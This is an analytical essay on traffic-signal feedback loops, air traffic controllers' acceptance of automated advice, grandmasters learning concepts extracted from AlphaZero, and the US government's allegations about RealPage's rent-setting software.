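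Suppose that route 2 takes two minutes longer than route 1 on empty roads. In light traffic the waits are short and everyone uses route 1. As traffic grows, both waits grow in the same proportion, until drivers would wait four minutes on route 1 and two on route 2, making the journeys equally long. If the waits rose to six minutes and three, route 2 would be a minute quicker, so drivers would move to it and P0 would give it more green time. While both routes are in use, four and two minutes are the only waits that follow P0 and keep the journeys equally long. Any further traffic goes to route 2, which has all the drivers and all the green time by the time the flow approaches 2,000 vehicles an hour.

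P0 needs only local delays and road widths, not a forecast of what drivers will do, and it gives drivers a reason to choose the road with room for them. Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015), in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, extended the result to general networks. They assumed that drivers may switch routes each day, but only to one that was quicker the day before. Likewise, green time may move only to traffic that was under more "pressure", defined as saturation flow multiplied by delay. Under fairly natural conditions, a network that can carry its traffic at the start continues to do so. They also found that two rival rules, adapted from 2013 proposals, can let queues grow indefinitely at a single junction that has enough capacity.

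In the simplest models, waiting cars take up no room, but real queues occupy road. Smith, Viti and colleagues (2023), in *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail*, later constructed an example in which P0 does not maximise capacity once queues take up space. In that example, P0 fails even if every road has a very large amount of room for queues, so a city could not count on longer queueing lanes to fix the problem.

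P0 can also settle into a poor pattern when traffic is moderate. In *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices* (2025), Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues, including Smith, studied a two-route network like the one above. Near full capacity, P0 did what Smith had claimed. But at about half of capacity, they found two stable patterns for the same amount of traffic. Everybody used the short route in one, while in the other drivers used both routes and the total travel time was higher.

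The pattern that appeared depended on earlier traffic. While traffic was building up, drivers stayed on the short route. After a peak had pushed many of them onto the long route, the signal kept giving that route green because drivers were using it, and drivers kept using it because it had green. This poor pattern lasted until traffic had fallen well below the level at which the pattern began. Satsukawa and colleagues apply this to the rise and fall of traffic within a day, which assumes that drivers settle into a new pattern within hours. The result also depends on the delay formula, since one commonly used setting produced a single pattern at every level of traffic.

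### An even split that suddenly tips

Two stable patterns can arise even when the routes are identical. In another of Smith's examples, both routes have the same length and the same saturation flow, s, and the signal equalises their degree of saturation, so each route's share of the green time equals its share of the traffic. An extra driver on route 1 slows travel along the road, which discourages other drivers from choosing it. But the signal also gives route 1 more green time, which shortens the wait there and encourages them.

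An even split is always an equilibrium, but it is stable only while the first effect is stronger. Smith shows that this requires the total flow, T, to stay below s − 4B/(As). A measures how much each extra vehicle slows the road, and B is a constant from Webster's formula for delay, equal to 0.45 when time is measured in minutes. If s is 30 vehicles a minute and A is 0.02, the threshold is 27 vehicles a minute.

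Suppose 55% of drivers happen to take route 1 one morning. At 25 vehicles a minute, traffic and the signal together delay them by 24.7 seconds each, against 23.5 on route 2, so some drivers switch back until the split is even again. At 28 vehicles a minute, the delays are 41.4 seconds on route 1 and 43.1 on route 2. More drivers then switch to route 1, the signal gives it more green time, and this continues until every driver uses route 1.

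As traffic increases, the even split becomes easier to upset before it disappears altogether. At 25 vehicles a minute, it recovers from any disturbance that puts less than about 82% of the traffic on one route. At 26.5, the limit is 69%, so a week of roadworks might push the split past that limit, and traffic would not return to an even split when the work ended.

With these numbers, at 28 vehicles a minute, each driver's trip takes only about four seconds longer when everyone uses one route than when traffic splits evenly. The people who live along that route are affected much more. If they asked the city why their street had all the traffic, an engineer who compared the two streets would find no difference to explain it.

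### Retiming downtown Denver in simulation

In 2009 Smith wrote that engineers had no reliable automatic way to find a change in signal settings that was certain to help a network once drivers had responded. In *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) propose a way to search for better settings without predicting drivers' full response. They call the problem performative because a timing plan changes the traffic later used to judge it.

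The simulated drivers reconsider their routes every 60 seconds during the day, and from one day to the next travellers also decide whether to drive at all. They give each day's experience a weight of one third when updating their expectations, so people who expected to lose nine minutes and lost twelve will expect to lose ten the following day. As travellers expect to lose more time, fewer of them drive, but traffic never falls below 1,500 vehicles an hour because some people will drive regardless. The program that sets the signals receives data about the resulting traffic but not about these rules.

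A timing plan is performatively stable if it is the best plan for the behaviour it produces. Suppose plan A is in use, attracts 3,000 drivers an hour, and is the best plan for that many drivers. Plan B would attract 2,500 and leave people better off overall, but it would do worse than A with 3,000. An engineer who tests both plans on today's traffic will therefore keep plan A. A plan is performatively optimal if it does best after everybody has responded to it. In this example, that could be plan B.

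Jiang and colleagues would prefer the optimal plan, but finding it requires knowing how every possible change in the signals would affect the number of trips. Engineers do not know this, so the method ignores the effect and aims for a stable plan, meaning one that no small change would improve given the current trips. This is a weaker condition than being optimal. Each day the method estimates how many people are travelling between each pair of places, tests 50 small random variations of the timings in a simulator, and adjusts the timings slightly in the direction that did better.

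A stable result is also not necessarily a good one. Smith's loop ends with every car and all the green time on route 1. This is performatively stable because, once all the traffic is there, no other timing would serve it better. The Denver method should avoid some bad outcomes of this kind because it tests plans on simulated drivers who can change routes. But it leaves out changes in the number of people who drive, so it has no such protection against their effects.

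The test network covers part of downtown Denver, and the method controls 28 of its 39 signals. It changes only the green splits, within a fixed 90-second cycle, over 60 simulated days. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the simulator's default timings, which mostly divide the green equally, and with Webster's method applied once, every day, or every day with smoothing. They also tested TuRBO, a program that searches for the best timings for the traffic it observes, running it either once or every 15 days.

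On the last day, average delays under the new method were ten seconds or less at 16 of the 28 junctions, ten to twenty seconds at 11, and slightly more than twenty seconds at one. When TuRBO was run once, 11 junctions had average delays of ten seconds or less. Running it every 15 days made traffic worse than running it once, which fits Smith's warning about repeatedly optimising for traffic that is about to change. Jiang and colleagues also found large day-to-day swings under the default timings. Those timings never changed, so the swings came from travellers reacting to earlier delays.

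They then tested each method's timings from day 50 on the same traffic. The heavy traffic was twice as much as the new method had on day 50.

| Timings from day 50 | Average wait, initial traffic (seconds) | Average wait, heavy traffic (seconds) | Vehicles per hour, initial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 248.7 | 339.8 | 3,769 |
| Webster, once | 228.5 | 291.1 | 3,819 |
| Webster, daily | 230.1 | 271.6 | 3,812 |
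| Webster, daily with smoothing | 219.3 | 282.6 | 3,838 |
| TuRBO, once | 225.4 | 272.1 | 3,790 |
| TuRBO, every 15 days | 223.7 | 284.6 | 3,816 |
| New method | 218.8 | 263.5 | 3,823 |

Most of the benefit comes from retiming the signals at all. With the initial traffic, the new method beats smoothed daily use of Webster's method by half a second but lets slightly fewer vehicles through. Its eight-second lead over the next best method in heavy traffic is more convincing, although the figures come without margins of error. It did about as well when Jiang and colleagues gave its simulator inaccurate trip counts and a wrong model of how drivers choose routes, problems that any city using it would have.

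Webster's method, applied daily, improved on the default timings and did not set off Smith's spiral in the Denver simulation. I would not read this as a refutation, because the spiral needs a short narrow route and a long wide one competing for green time at the same signal, in traffic close to capacity, and a street grid may have few such places. It may also have helped that the simulated travellers could stay at home and that every direction kept at least five seconds of green. Still, the result suggests that the spiral is a hazard of particular junctions and that ordinary retiming usually helps.

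The speed of the loop also matters. Most urban signals still have fixed timings, which engineers revise every three to five years, according to Jiang and colleagues. At that pace, the ten retimings in the textbook example would take at least thirty years, and the city around the junction would have changed far more than the signal. Software that adjusts timings every day could make ten changes in two weeks.

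### What drivers do on real roads

All these results come from models, and none of the studies follows real drivers after a signal retiming. Smith called for careful real-life trials. The available field evidence is about route choice more generally, and the strongest of it is about navigation apps.

Drivers differ in how readily they switch routes. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information on Driver* (2020) describes patterns that researchers had seen when people repeatedly made the same trip with a choice of two routes. Some tried both, chose one and never changed again, while others kept switching. A driver who has settled on route 2 won't discover that route 1 has become quicker, so the loop should run more slowly than if everyone compared routes every day. But the loop can run even if only some drivers switch, and an app can tell a driver about a quicker route she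 has never tried.

Google has the best evidence that apps can change a city's traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. Google chose roughly 100 congested stretches of road in each city. On some days Google Maps steered trips away from them onto routes that took about as long, and on other days it worked as usual. Fewer than 2% of the trips Google observed received a different recommendation. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35% on all the affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic.

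Alternating the days makes this much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it is still a company's account of its own product, and the benefits are small. It does show that enough drivers follow recommendations to change measured speeds.

Apps can also send traffic through places where residents do not want it. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* quotes Yves Orgebin, mayor of Tremuson, a French town of fewer than 2,200 people beside a busy expressway. He says that as soon as the expressway slows down, the apps send cars and lorries through the town centre, on a road that was never meant for them. One mayor's complaint does not show how common this is, and a few drivers would have found the short cut without an app. Simulation results are mixed. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024),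 which models four commercial services, finds that they reduce carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic. It also cites a Google simulation in Salt Lake City in which the company's routing cut travel times by 6.5%.

A routing app also adapts to traffic at the junction, and it may do so within minutes. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, analysed drivers who use live information to choose among parallel routes. They could guarantee a stable traffic pattern only if the information did not react too sharply to traffic. If twice as many drivers arrive, or if drivers respond twice as strongly, the information must react half as sharply for the guarantee to hold. Raw travel times may react more sharply than this limit allows and send drivers back and forth between routes.

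Roadside message signs can cause a similar problem that develops more slowly. *Day-to-day dynamic traffic assignment model with variable message signs* (Han, Mascia and colleagues, 2018) modelled part of Glasgow, with drivers who learned from experience whether to trust the signs. In the model, the signs made traffic worse in the long run.

### What an operator would need to know

An operator would find Smith's loop hard to see, because each retiming reduces delay at first. Delay then rises again over the following weeks, as it also does when a city grows. To tell the two causes apart, the operator would need months of traffic counts from both routes and a record of every change to the green split. If traffic on route 1 rises after each increase in its green time while the total for both routes stays the same, drivers are probably switching routes in response to the signal.

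That comparison works only if the operator knows that the two streets serve the same trips. Detectors count passing cars but do not record where they came from or where they are going. Boyles and colleagues explain that counts alone cannot supply this information, because a city divided into 100 zones has 9,900 possible combinations of origin and destination and far fewer streets with detectors. In practice, infinitely many patterns of trips would produce the same counts, and they would respond differently to a retiming. Phone data helps, but companies often blur the start and end of each trip for privacy, and people who share their location are not typical of all travelers.

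Lost capacity is even harder to see. Detectors can count only the vehicles that get through, so drivers who give up and stay home do not appear in the data. At the end of Smith's loop, route 1 has a permanent green, and 1,000 vehicles an hour use every second of it. The degree of saturation, the measure SCATS relies on, therefore shows no wasted green time. To notice the loss, the operator would have to look at the empty street beside route 1 and know that it could carry twice as much traffic.

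Correcting the problem would look like a mistake at first, because the operator would have to move green time from a long queue to a street with hardly any cars, and total delay would rise until drivers noticed and changed routes. An operator whose job is to reduce that evening's queues will not do this on his own initiative. Somebody with authority over the signals would need to approve several weeks of longer delays and decide beforehand how long to wait for drivers to respond.

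Even then, the city would need to separate the effect of the signal from other changes. Google could switch its routing on and off from day to day because drivers follow an app's directions on the same trip. Drivers take longer to learn a signal's timings, so a trial of signals would need blocks of several weeks, or similar junctions elsewhere for comparison. It would also help to know what the apps were doing. Arora and Kreidieh do not mention whether signal engineers in the ten cities knew on which days Google's routing was switched on. An engineer comparing two timings during those six months could have credited the signal with an improvement that came from the app.

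## Whether experts accept and can learn a machine's strategy

A signal engineer can watch a new timing for several weeks before deciding whether it works, but an air traffic controller may have fifteen seconds to accept or reject a machine's advice about two aircraft that are about to pass too close. She has to recognise good advice without waiting for evidence. In experiments with controllers, researchers have mainly counted how often they accept advice. A study of chess grandmasters used a harder test by measuring whether experts could learn to find a machine's moves themselves.

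### One conflict, several safe answers

Controllers who handle aircraft in cruise keep every pair at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If they expect a pair to come closer than that, they call it a conflict and tell one or both pilots to change heading, speed or height. Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly at eight nautical miles a minute on tracks that cross at right angles. One is 80 miles from the crossing and the other is 84. If neither changes course or speed, they will pass 2.8 miles apart. Slowing the farther aircraft by 5% increases that to 5.8 miles. The controller could also turn either aircraft or have one climb, and experienced controllers disagree about which solution is best.

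Engineers have tried to build software that calculates the best answer for air traffic controllers. Westin (2017) writes in *Strategic Conformance*, his doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, that several of these attempts failed because controllers would not accept the advice. For example, a program might always choose the shortest route, while a controller prefers to put two aircraft on diverging courses, which guarantees that they stay apart. Westin uses "strategic conformance" to mean the match between how a machine and its user would solve a problem. He wanted to know whether a closer match would make controllers more willing to take advice.

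### Controllers who received their own solutions

A real program would match a controller's style only roughly, so Westin and his colleagues Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst did not use one. In a European research project called MUFASA, they recorded how controllers resolved conflicts and later showed them the recordings, presented as a machine's advice.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve were handling en-route traffic, three were trainees near the end of their training, and one worked in a tower. In the first week they resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. Westin and his colleagues rotated each of four basic traffic scenes into four versions and renamed the entry and exit points, so the controllers met each conflict four times without realising it. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, so the controllers could change only heading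 and speed.

The controllers came back in the fourth week and worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half came from a colleague who had moved a different aircraft, given a different kind of instruction or turned the aircraft the other way. Controllers had fifteen seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and if they rejected it, they could resolve the conflict their own way. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

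| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond (seconds) | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Time to accept (seconds) | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Time to reject (seconds) | 6.0 | 7.2 |

A gap of 18 percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). Westin reports 512 pieces of advice, but sixteen controllers with sixteen runs each would have received only 256. The experiment compared two rules for unanswered advice, one under which it lapsed and one under which it took effect. Perhaps each controller completed all sixteen runs under each rule, which would explain the total of 512. Acceptance was about the same under both rules because controllers almost always answered in time.

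### Why they turned down a quarter of their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 solutions they had come up with themselves a few weeks earlier, which Westin found more striking than the gap. They may have done so because they distrust machines in general, dislike taking advice from anyone, or do not solve the same conflict the same way each time.

Westin tested the first explanation by telling five experienced controllers that advice came either from a person or from a machine. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but their decisions in the simulator showed no preference. Five people are too few to rule out a modest bias, though a strong one would probably have been visible.

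Inconsistency is a better-supported explanation. Westin analysed how controllers in his experiments had resolved repeated conflicts by hand. He found that they were consistent about the broad plan, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of another or behind it, but not about details such as whether to turn left or right and by how much. A controller who always sends the second aircraft behind the first might turn it right on Monday and left on Thursday. Because the replayed advice copied the earlier turn exactly, it could look like someone else's idea. Some of the first-week solutions may also have been poor ones that the controller had since learned to avoid.

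The display also influenced the solutions. Nine trainees used two versions of a tool that marks safe and unsafe headings around an aircraft. One version gave more information about how the conflicting aircraft would move relative to each other. The trainees understood this version better, and with it they more often resolved conflicts by changing speed, or speed and heading together. A controller's own strategy therefore depends partly on what the display makes easy to see. If a company trained a program to copy its controllers and then installed a new display, the program might soon be copying habits the controllers had dropped.

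### Help that follows a bad decision

The MUFASA controllers received advice in every run of the second simulation, whether or not they needed it. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested a system that offers advice only after a controller has made her own task harder. Controllers under pressure sometimes create a new conflict while resolving another. In one study that IJtsma and colleagues cite, this happened in half of the resolutions that followed an urgent conflict alert.

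Their system predicts how close each pair of aircraft will come, and when. Before and after each instruction from the controller, it counts the pairs heading for a conflict within a set time, typically five minutes. A rise in the count does not always mean a bad decision, because in some traffic every instruction creates a new conflict. The system therefore generates four alternatives and records a "self-complicating" decision only if the controller's instruction raised the count by more than the best alternative would have. Suppose the controller tells an aircraft to turn, which resolves one conflict and creates two, a net rise of one. The decision counts as self-complicating if an alternative would have resolved the first conflict without creating any, but not if even the best alternative would have created two.

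At first the system only warns of conflicts, with a visual alert 130 seconds before two aircraft would come too close and a sound at 60 seconds. Once the controller has made a certain number of decisions that complicate her own work, the system also proposes solutions, and she has fifteen seconds to accept or reject each one. IJtsma and colleagues varied how many of these decisions triggered the proposals in a simplified simulation with human participants. They measured traffic safety and efficiency, the participants' workload and how readily they accepted the help.

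Traffic was safer and flowed more efficiently with these interventions than without them. But participants who received more help were more frustrated, accepted less of it, and did not rate their workload lower. IJtsma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of inferring what a person intends. For example, a controller may create a second conflict knowing that an instruction she must give in two minutes will remove it, but the system would count her plan as a mistake. The researchers suggest that software should help controllers take in and combine information and leave the decisions to them.

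That conclusion gives a lot of weight to how participants felt. If the safety gain also occurred in real traffic, an air navigation authority might reasonably accept some frustration. But controllers who resent a tool may stop using it, and the gain would disappear.

### Leaving conflicts to the controller

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a digital assistant from a newer European project. CODA can take over only non-critical tasks, the ones that keep traffic orderly and efficient, while the controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In its manual mode, CODA monitors and informs the controller. In a second mode, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm it. In a third, it starts the action itself and tells the controller, who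 can veto it. CODA switches between modes according to the traffic, the number of tasks and an estimate of how ready the controller is. That estimate could draw on measurements of brain activity or heart rate.

Veyrié and colleagues held workshops with expert controllers to learn what they would accept from an assistant. They used the answers to set requirements for which tasks the assistant may take, when it may change modes, how far ahead it should show what is coming and how selective its explanations should be. The interface shows who is responsible for each task and gives short reasons that the controller can act on, because long explanations would add to the work the assistant is meant to reduce. This design study does not measure whether the assistant improves performance.

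Despite the ban on helping with conflicts, the assistant may still affect which ones the controller has to resolve, because it arranges the flow of traffic and orderly traffic produces fewer conflicts. The difference between confirming and vetoing could matter more here than in the MUFASA experiment, where controllers nearly always answered within the fifteen seconds. A busy controller may not answer at all, in which case an action that needs confirmation stops, while one that is only subject to veto continues. Automation complacency would make silence more common as the assistant proved reliable.

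Short reasons may be all that a controller can use during a shift. Pham, Ali and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that when time is short, people need to see what a machine is doing at that moment, while explanations mainly help them understand the machine better for later occasions. If so, controllers would have to learn a machine's strategy away from their desks, when they have time to study it. Nobody tried to teach a machine's strategy in these air traffic experiments, but researchers have tried to do so in chess.

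### Finding an idea inside a chess program

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure follows those moves several turns ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be detected in the network's internal numbers, even though its training included no human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not have.

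Schut and colleagues began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero rated best and several lines that it had searched and rated lower. The network turns every position along these lines into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a scoring rule that gave positions in the top-rated line higher scores than those in the other lines at every step. If the lists had only three numbers, and the top-rated line led to (2, 5, 1) while a worse one led to (2, 3, 4), scoring by the second number alone would separate them, 5 to 3. The real lists contained up to 16,384 numbers, and the researchers looked for a rule that used as few of them as possible. Each rule is a candidate concept, and other positions where the same rule separates good lines from bad ones serve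 as examples of it.

The search produces many candidate concepts, including ideas that people already know and rules that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues used two checks to remove these. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the test positions, trained it on some of the concept's examples and tested it on the rest. It learned much more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from grandmasters' games. The first check removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 18 in every thousand.

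In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

### What four grandmasters learned

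Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The grandmasters then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the study session and which came after, and they counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

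| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. That is an impressive gain for lifelong students of chess who had looked at a dozen or so examples, if the examples caused it.

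The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, the standard error must be at least about 0.3, because each change is a whole number of puzzles. The gain might still be distinguishable from zero, but by a much smaller margin. Five of the eleven extra solutions came from one grandmaster, who had solved no puzzles the first time.

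A larger problem is that all four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to the concepts they were later tested on. Nobody spent the same time on other AlphaZero positions, so the experiment cannot separate learning a concept from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues had included that comparison when they trained the early version of AlphaZero. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may have been primed to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, though they think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. That is plausible, but a grandmaster who had just seen a dozen surprising answers could reasonably come to distrust the natural move in the next puzzle. This would raise his score here and lower it in ordinary positions, where the natural move is usually right. Testing the grandmasters on concepts they had not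 studied would have shown how much of the gain came from this distrust.

The scoring may also miss some of what the grandmasters understood. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. One called a move wrong in practice. A move can be best for a program that can calculate its consequences and still be a bad choice for a person who has to find the next ten moves at the board. A player who rejects a move for this reason has understood the idea well enough to decide against it, but the experiment counts the choice as a failure. Schut and colleagues call the results a proof of concept, which seems about right.

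### Accepting advice without understanding it

The MUFASA results suggest that acceptance, though easy to count, doesn't show understanding. Controllers accepted 57% of the advice in quiet traffic and 75% in busy traffic, even though busy traffic should make advice harder to understand. They also tended to answer faster when it was busy. Westin thinks that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully.

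Controllers' ratings after each run fit this explanation. They rated a colleague's solution almost half a standard deviation below average in quiet traffic, but about average in busy traffic. The solutions were no more like their own in busy traffic, so the controllers probably either became less particular or had less time to notice what they disliked. The evidence for this shift is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce a pattern of that size nearly one time in ten.

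Rejection isn't a reliable sign of confusion either. Controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions, which they presumably understood.

The experiment also could not show whether controllers would catch dangerous advice. Westin and his colleagues told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and choosing among safe solutions is largely a matter of taste. A controller who supervises a real program needs to catch the rare piece of advice that would put two aircraft on a collision course. Familiar advice might make such an error harder to catch, because people may check less carefully when the first half of a plan looks like their own. Westin similarly warns that a machine that resembles its user could gain trust regardless of how well it performs.

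### What familiar advice costs

A program that only recommends what the controller would have done anyway cannot improve on her decisions, even if she accepts all its advice. Suppose instead that each of its solutions saves a minute of flying time compared with hers, and that she uses her own solution whenever she rejects the advice. If controllers accepted this advice as often as they accepted a colleague's solutions, they would save an average of 34 seconds per conflict.

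The case for familiar advice therefore depends on other benefits. It saved the MUFASA controllers about a second per decision. It may also keep controllers from giving up on a new tool, and Westin thinks it could be most useful when an organisation first introduces one. A controller who rejects four pieces of advice in ten may decide the program is not worth having and stop using it, which would reduce the average saving to zero.

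A program might be able to follow controllers' broad plans and calculate the best heading within them. Controllers are consistent about which aircraft should pass behind the other but much less consistent about the exact turn, so this would preserve the part of the strategy they care about and still let the program improve the turn. The MUFASA experiment did not test this combination, because its unfamiliar advice could differ from a controller's own solution in either the choice of aircraft or the turn.

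In chess, a strategy's advantage may come from the part that looks wrong. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where an enemy pawn could attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Although the detour appears to waste a move, it tempts Black to advance the pawn, which weakens the king's defences. White can later come out ahead by giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. A program that followed the grandmaster's plan would have skipped the detour and missed this advantage.

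Some evidence suggests that this extends beyond one odd position. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its better play. This fits the idea that the network's strength comes partly from something other than human concepts, but the deeper layers may instead use the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

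### From solving puzzles to judging advice

The grandmasters' second set of puzzles used new positions, so any improvement was more than memory. But the experiment tested whether they could find AlphaZero's move, whereas someone supervising a machine has to judge whether a move it has already chosen is good or a mistake. Some people could do this without being able to find the move themselves, just as a reader can follow a proof she could not have written. Others might learn to produce moves in the machine's style without getting better at noticing when that style fails.

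The grandmasters studied only examples in which the concept worked. Such examples teach a player what to do when the concept applies, but little about when it stops applying. The bishop's detour is worthwhile only if Black responds by advancing the pawn, and a player who has learned the manoeuvre might try it where Black has a better reply. Schut and colleagues also kept only about 2% of their candidate concepts, partly because another network could learn those. The grandmasters therefore learned a few teachable parts of AlphaZero's play, and the move that a supervisor most needs to judge could come from any other part.

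The grandmasters also had no rule to fall back on. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term aims, which would fit many good chess moves. They admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts and that the examples have no obvious common feature. A grandmaster may therefore find AlphaZero's move without being able to explain the strategy behind it. Finding the move is enough to win a game, but an accident investigator who asked a controller why she had approved an instruction would expect an explanation.

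A better test would mix the machine's best moves with plausible mistakes and ask experts to tell them apart. One group would study the machine's strategy beforehand, and another would spend the same time on unrelated positions. Researchers could run the same test for air traffic control in a simulator, planting a few unsafe instructions among the good advice. Controllers would have fifteen seconds for each answer, whereas the grandmasters had time to analyse each position in depth. If controllers who had studied the program caught more of the planted errors without rejecting more of the good advice, that would be reasonable evidence that they had learned to judge its strategy.

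## Rent-setting software and the managers who use it

An expert who has learned to judge a machine's advice still judges it one decision at a time. Property managers in the United States could judge rents this way and reject any that their software recommended. Even so, according to the US government, competing landlords came to share a strategy of raising rents together and resisting cuts.

The software comes from RealPage, a Texas company that by its own estimate has at least 80% of the American market for commercial programs that recommend rents. The government sued it in August 2024 and added six property companies as defendants in January 2025. The Justice Department's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), gives a detailed account of how the software worked, but it is one side's case. RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit" (Fortune,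 2024) and later settled with the department without a trial or any admission. The settlement left the department's allegations about the software and its reading of the remarks it quotes from RealPage's staff untested.

### From a signed lease to the next recommendation

The case centres on two products, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). According to the Justice Department, they collected data from landlords' records every night, including the rent each tenant agreed to pay after discounts, the length of the lease and the number of new applications. Advertisements show only asking rents and leave out renewals. RealPage also drew on data from customers of its other products. In all, it had data on more than 16 million homes, about 3 million of them in buildings that used YieldStar or AIRM.

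The software recommended a rent for each floor plan, a group of similar flats in one building. It chose comparable buildings nearby, calculated their range of rents and forecast how many leases tenants would sign in the building it was pricing. If signings were below or above the forecast, it recommended changing the rent, using competitors' data to estimate how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent.

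The software also recommended rent changes when a building's own supply and demand were in balance. Suppose comparable buildings charge between $1,500 and $1,900 and a manager charges $1,700, the midpoint. If both ends of the range rise by $40, the software recommends about $1,740 to keep the building in the same position, although nothing in the building has changed. Leases signed at $1,740 then become part of the data behind the recommendations for nearby buildings.

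A rule like this makes rents move together, but it would follow a falling market as readily as a rising one. The Justice Department alleges that extra rules, which RealPage called guardrails, pushed the recommended rents upwards. If the day's best rent would bring in more revenue than the previous day's, the software recommended it; if it would bring in less, the software recommended the recent average instead. Recommendations could exceed the top of the local range but never go below the bottom.

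Another guardrail, "revenue protection", dealt with weak demand. Suppose a landlord wants to fill ten empty flats. The software predicts seven tenants at $1,500, the lowest rent nearby, and ten at $1,300. Ten tenants would bring in $13,000 a month, compared with $10,500 from seven, but the software will not go below $1,500. It lowers the target to seven leases and searches for the highest rent at which the landlord can sign seven.

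In June 2023, a landlord with many empty flats told RealPage that "something in your model is broken". RealPage replied that the model predicted more revenue from leasing fewer flats at higher rents. But one of the company's data scientists wrote that the model "really wants to reduce rent" and that a restriction prevented it. If RealPage's reply was right, the software was giving the landlord good advice. If the data scientist was right, the landlord was losing income, and its competitors benefited because they didn't have to match a lower rent. A landlord acting alone has no reason to accept that loss, but a group of landlords might if they all held back from cutting rents.

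### Why accepting was easier than refusing

Property managers had to review the recommendations by 9:30 each morning. According to the Justice Department, they could accept all of them at once but had to reject them one floor plan at a time, with a written reason for each. The reason had to be something the model could not account for, such as nearby construction. If a RealPage pricing adviser disagreed with the reason, the dispute went to a regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss.

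RealPage asked managers for reasons only when they disagreed with the software, so a manager who accepted a bad rent increase did not have to explain why. Asking for reasons is sensible, but asking about a random sample of both acceptances and rejections would have produced a more useful record without making it easier to accept than to reject.

Landlords could also use an auto-approve setting, which RealPage called auto-accept. By default, it allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, though landlords could alter these limits. Within the default limits, a rent of $1,500 could reach about $2,041 in four weeks without anyone confirming an increase, although the software would rarely recommend such a steep rise. Under a partial version of the setting, if the software recommended a 5% increase and the daily limit was 4%, a 4% increase went through. The rest could follow the next day if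 the recommendation stood.

The department says RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn on the setting with limits of 0%, which meant it approved nothing. The adviser then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. Internal training material described building enough trust that clients would accept every recommendation. If this account is right, RealPage was encouraging automation complacency, which usually develops without anyone intending it.

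RealPage has noted that landlords are free to reject its recommendations, according to PBS. The government doesn't dispute that they could, but it argues that RealPage made this hard to do and that rejecting a recommendation had less effect than it seemed to.

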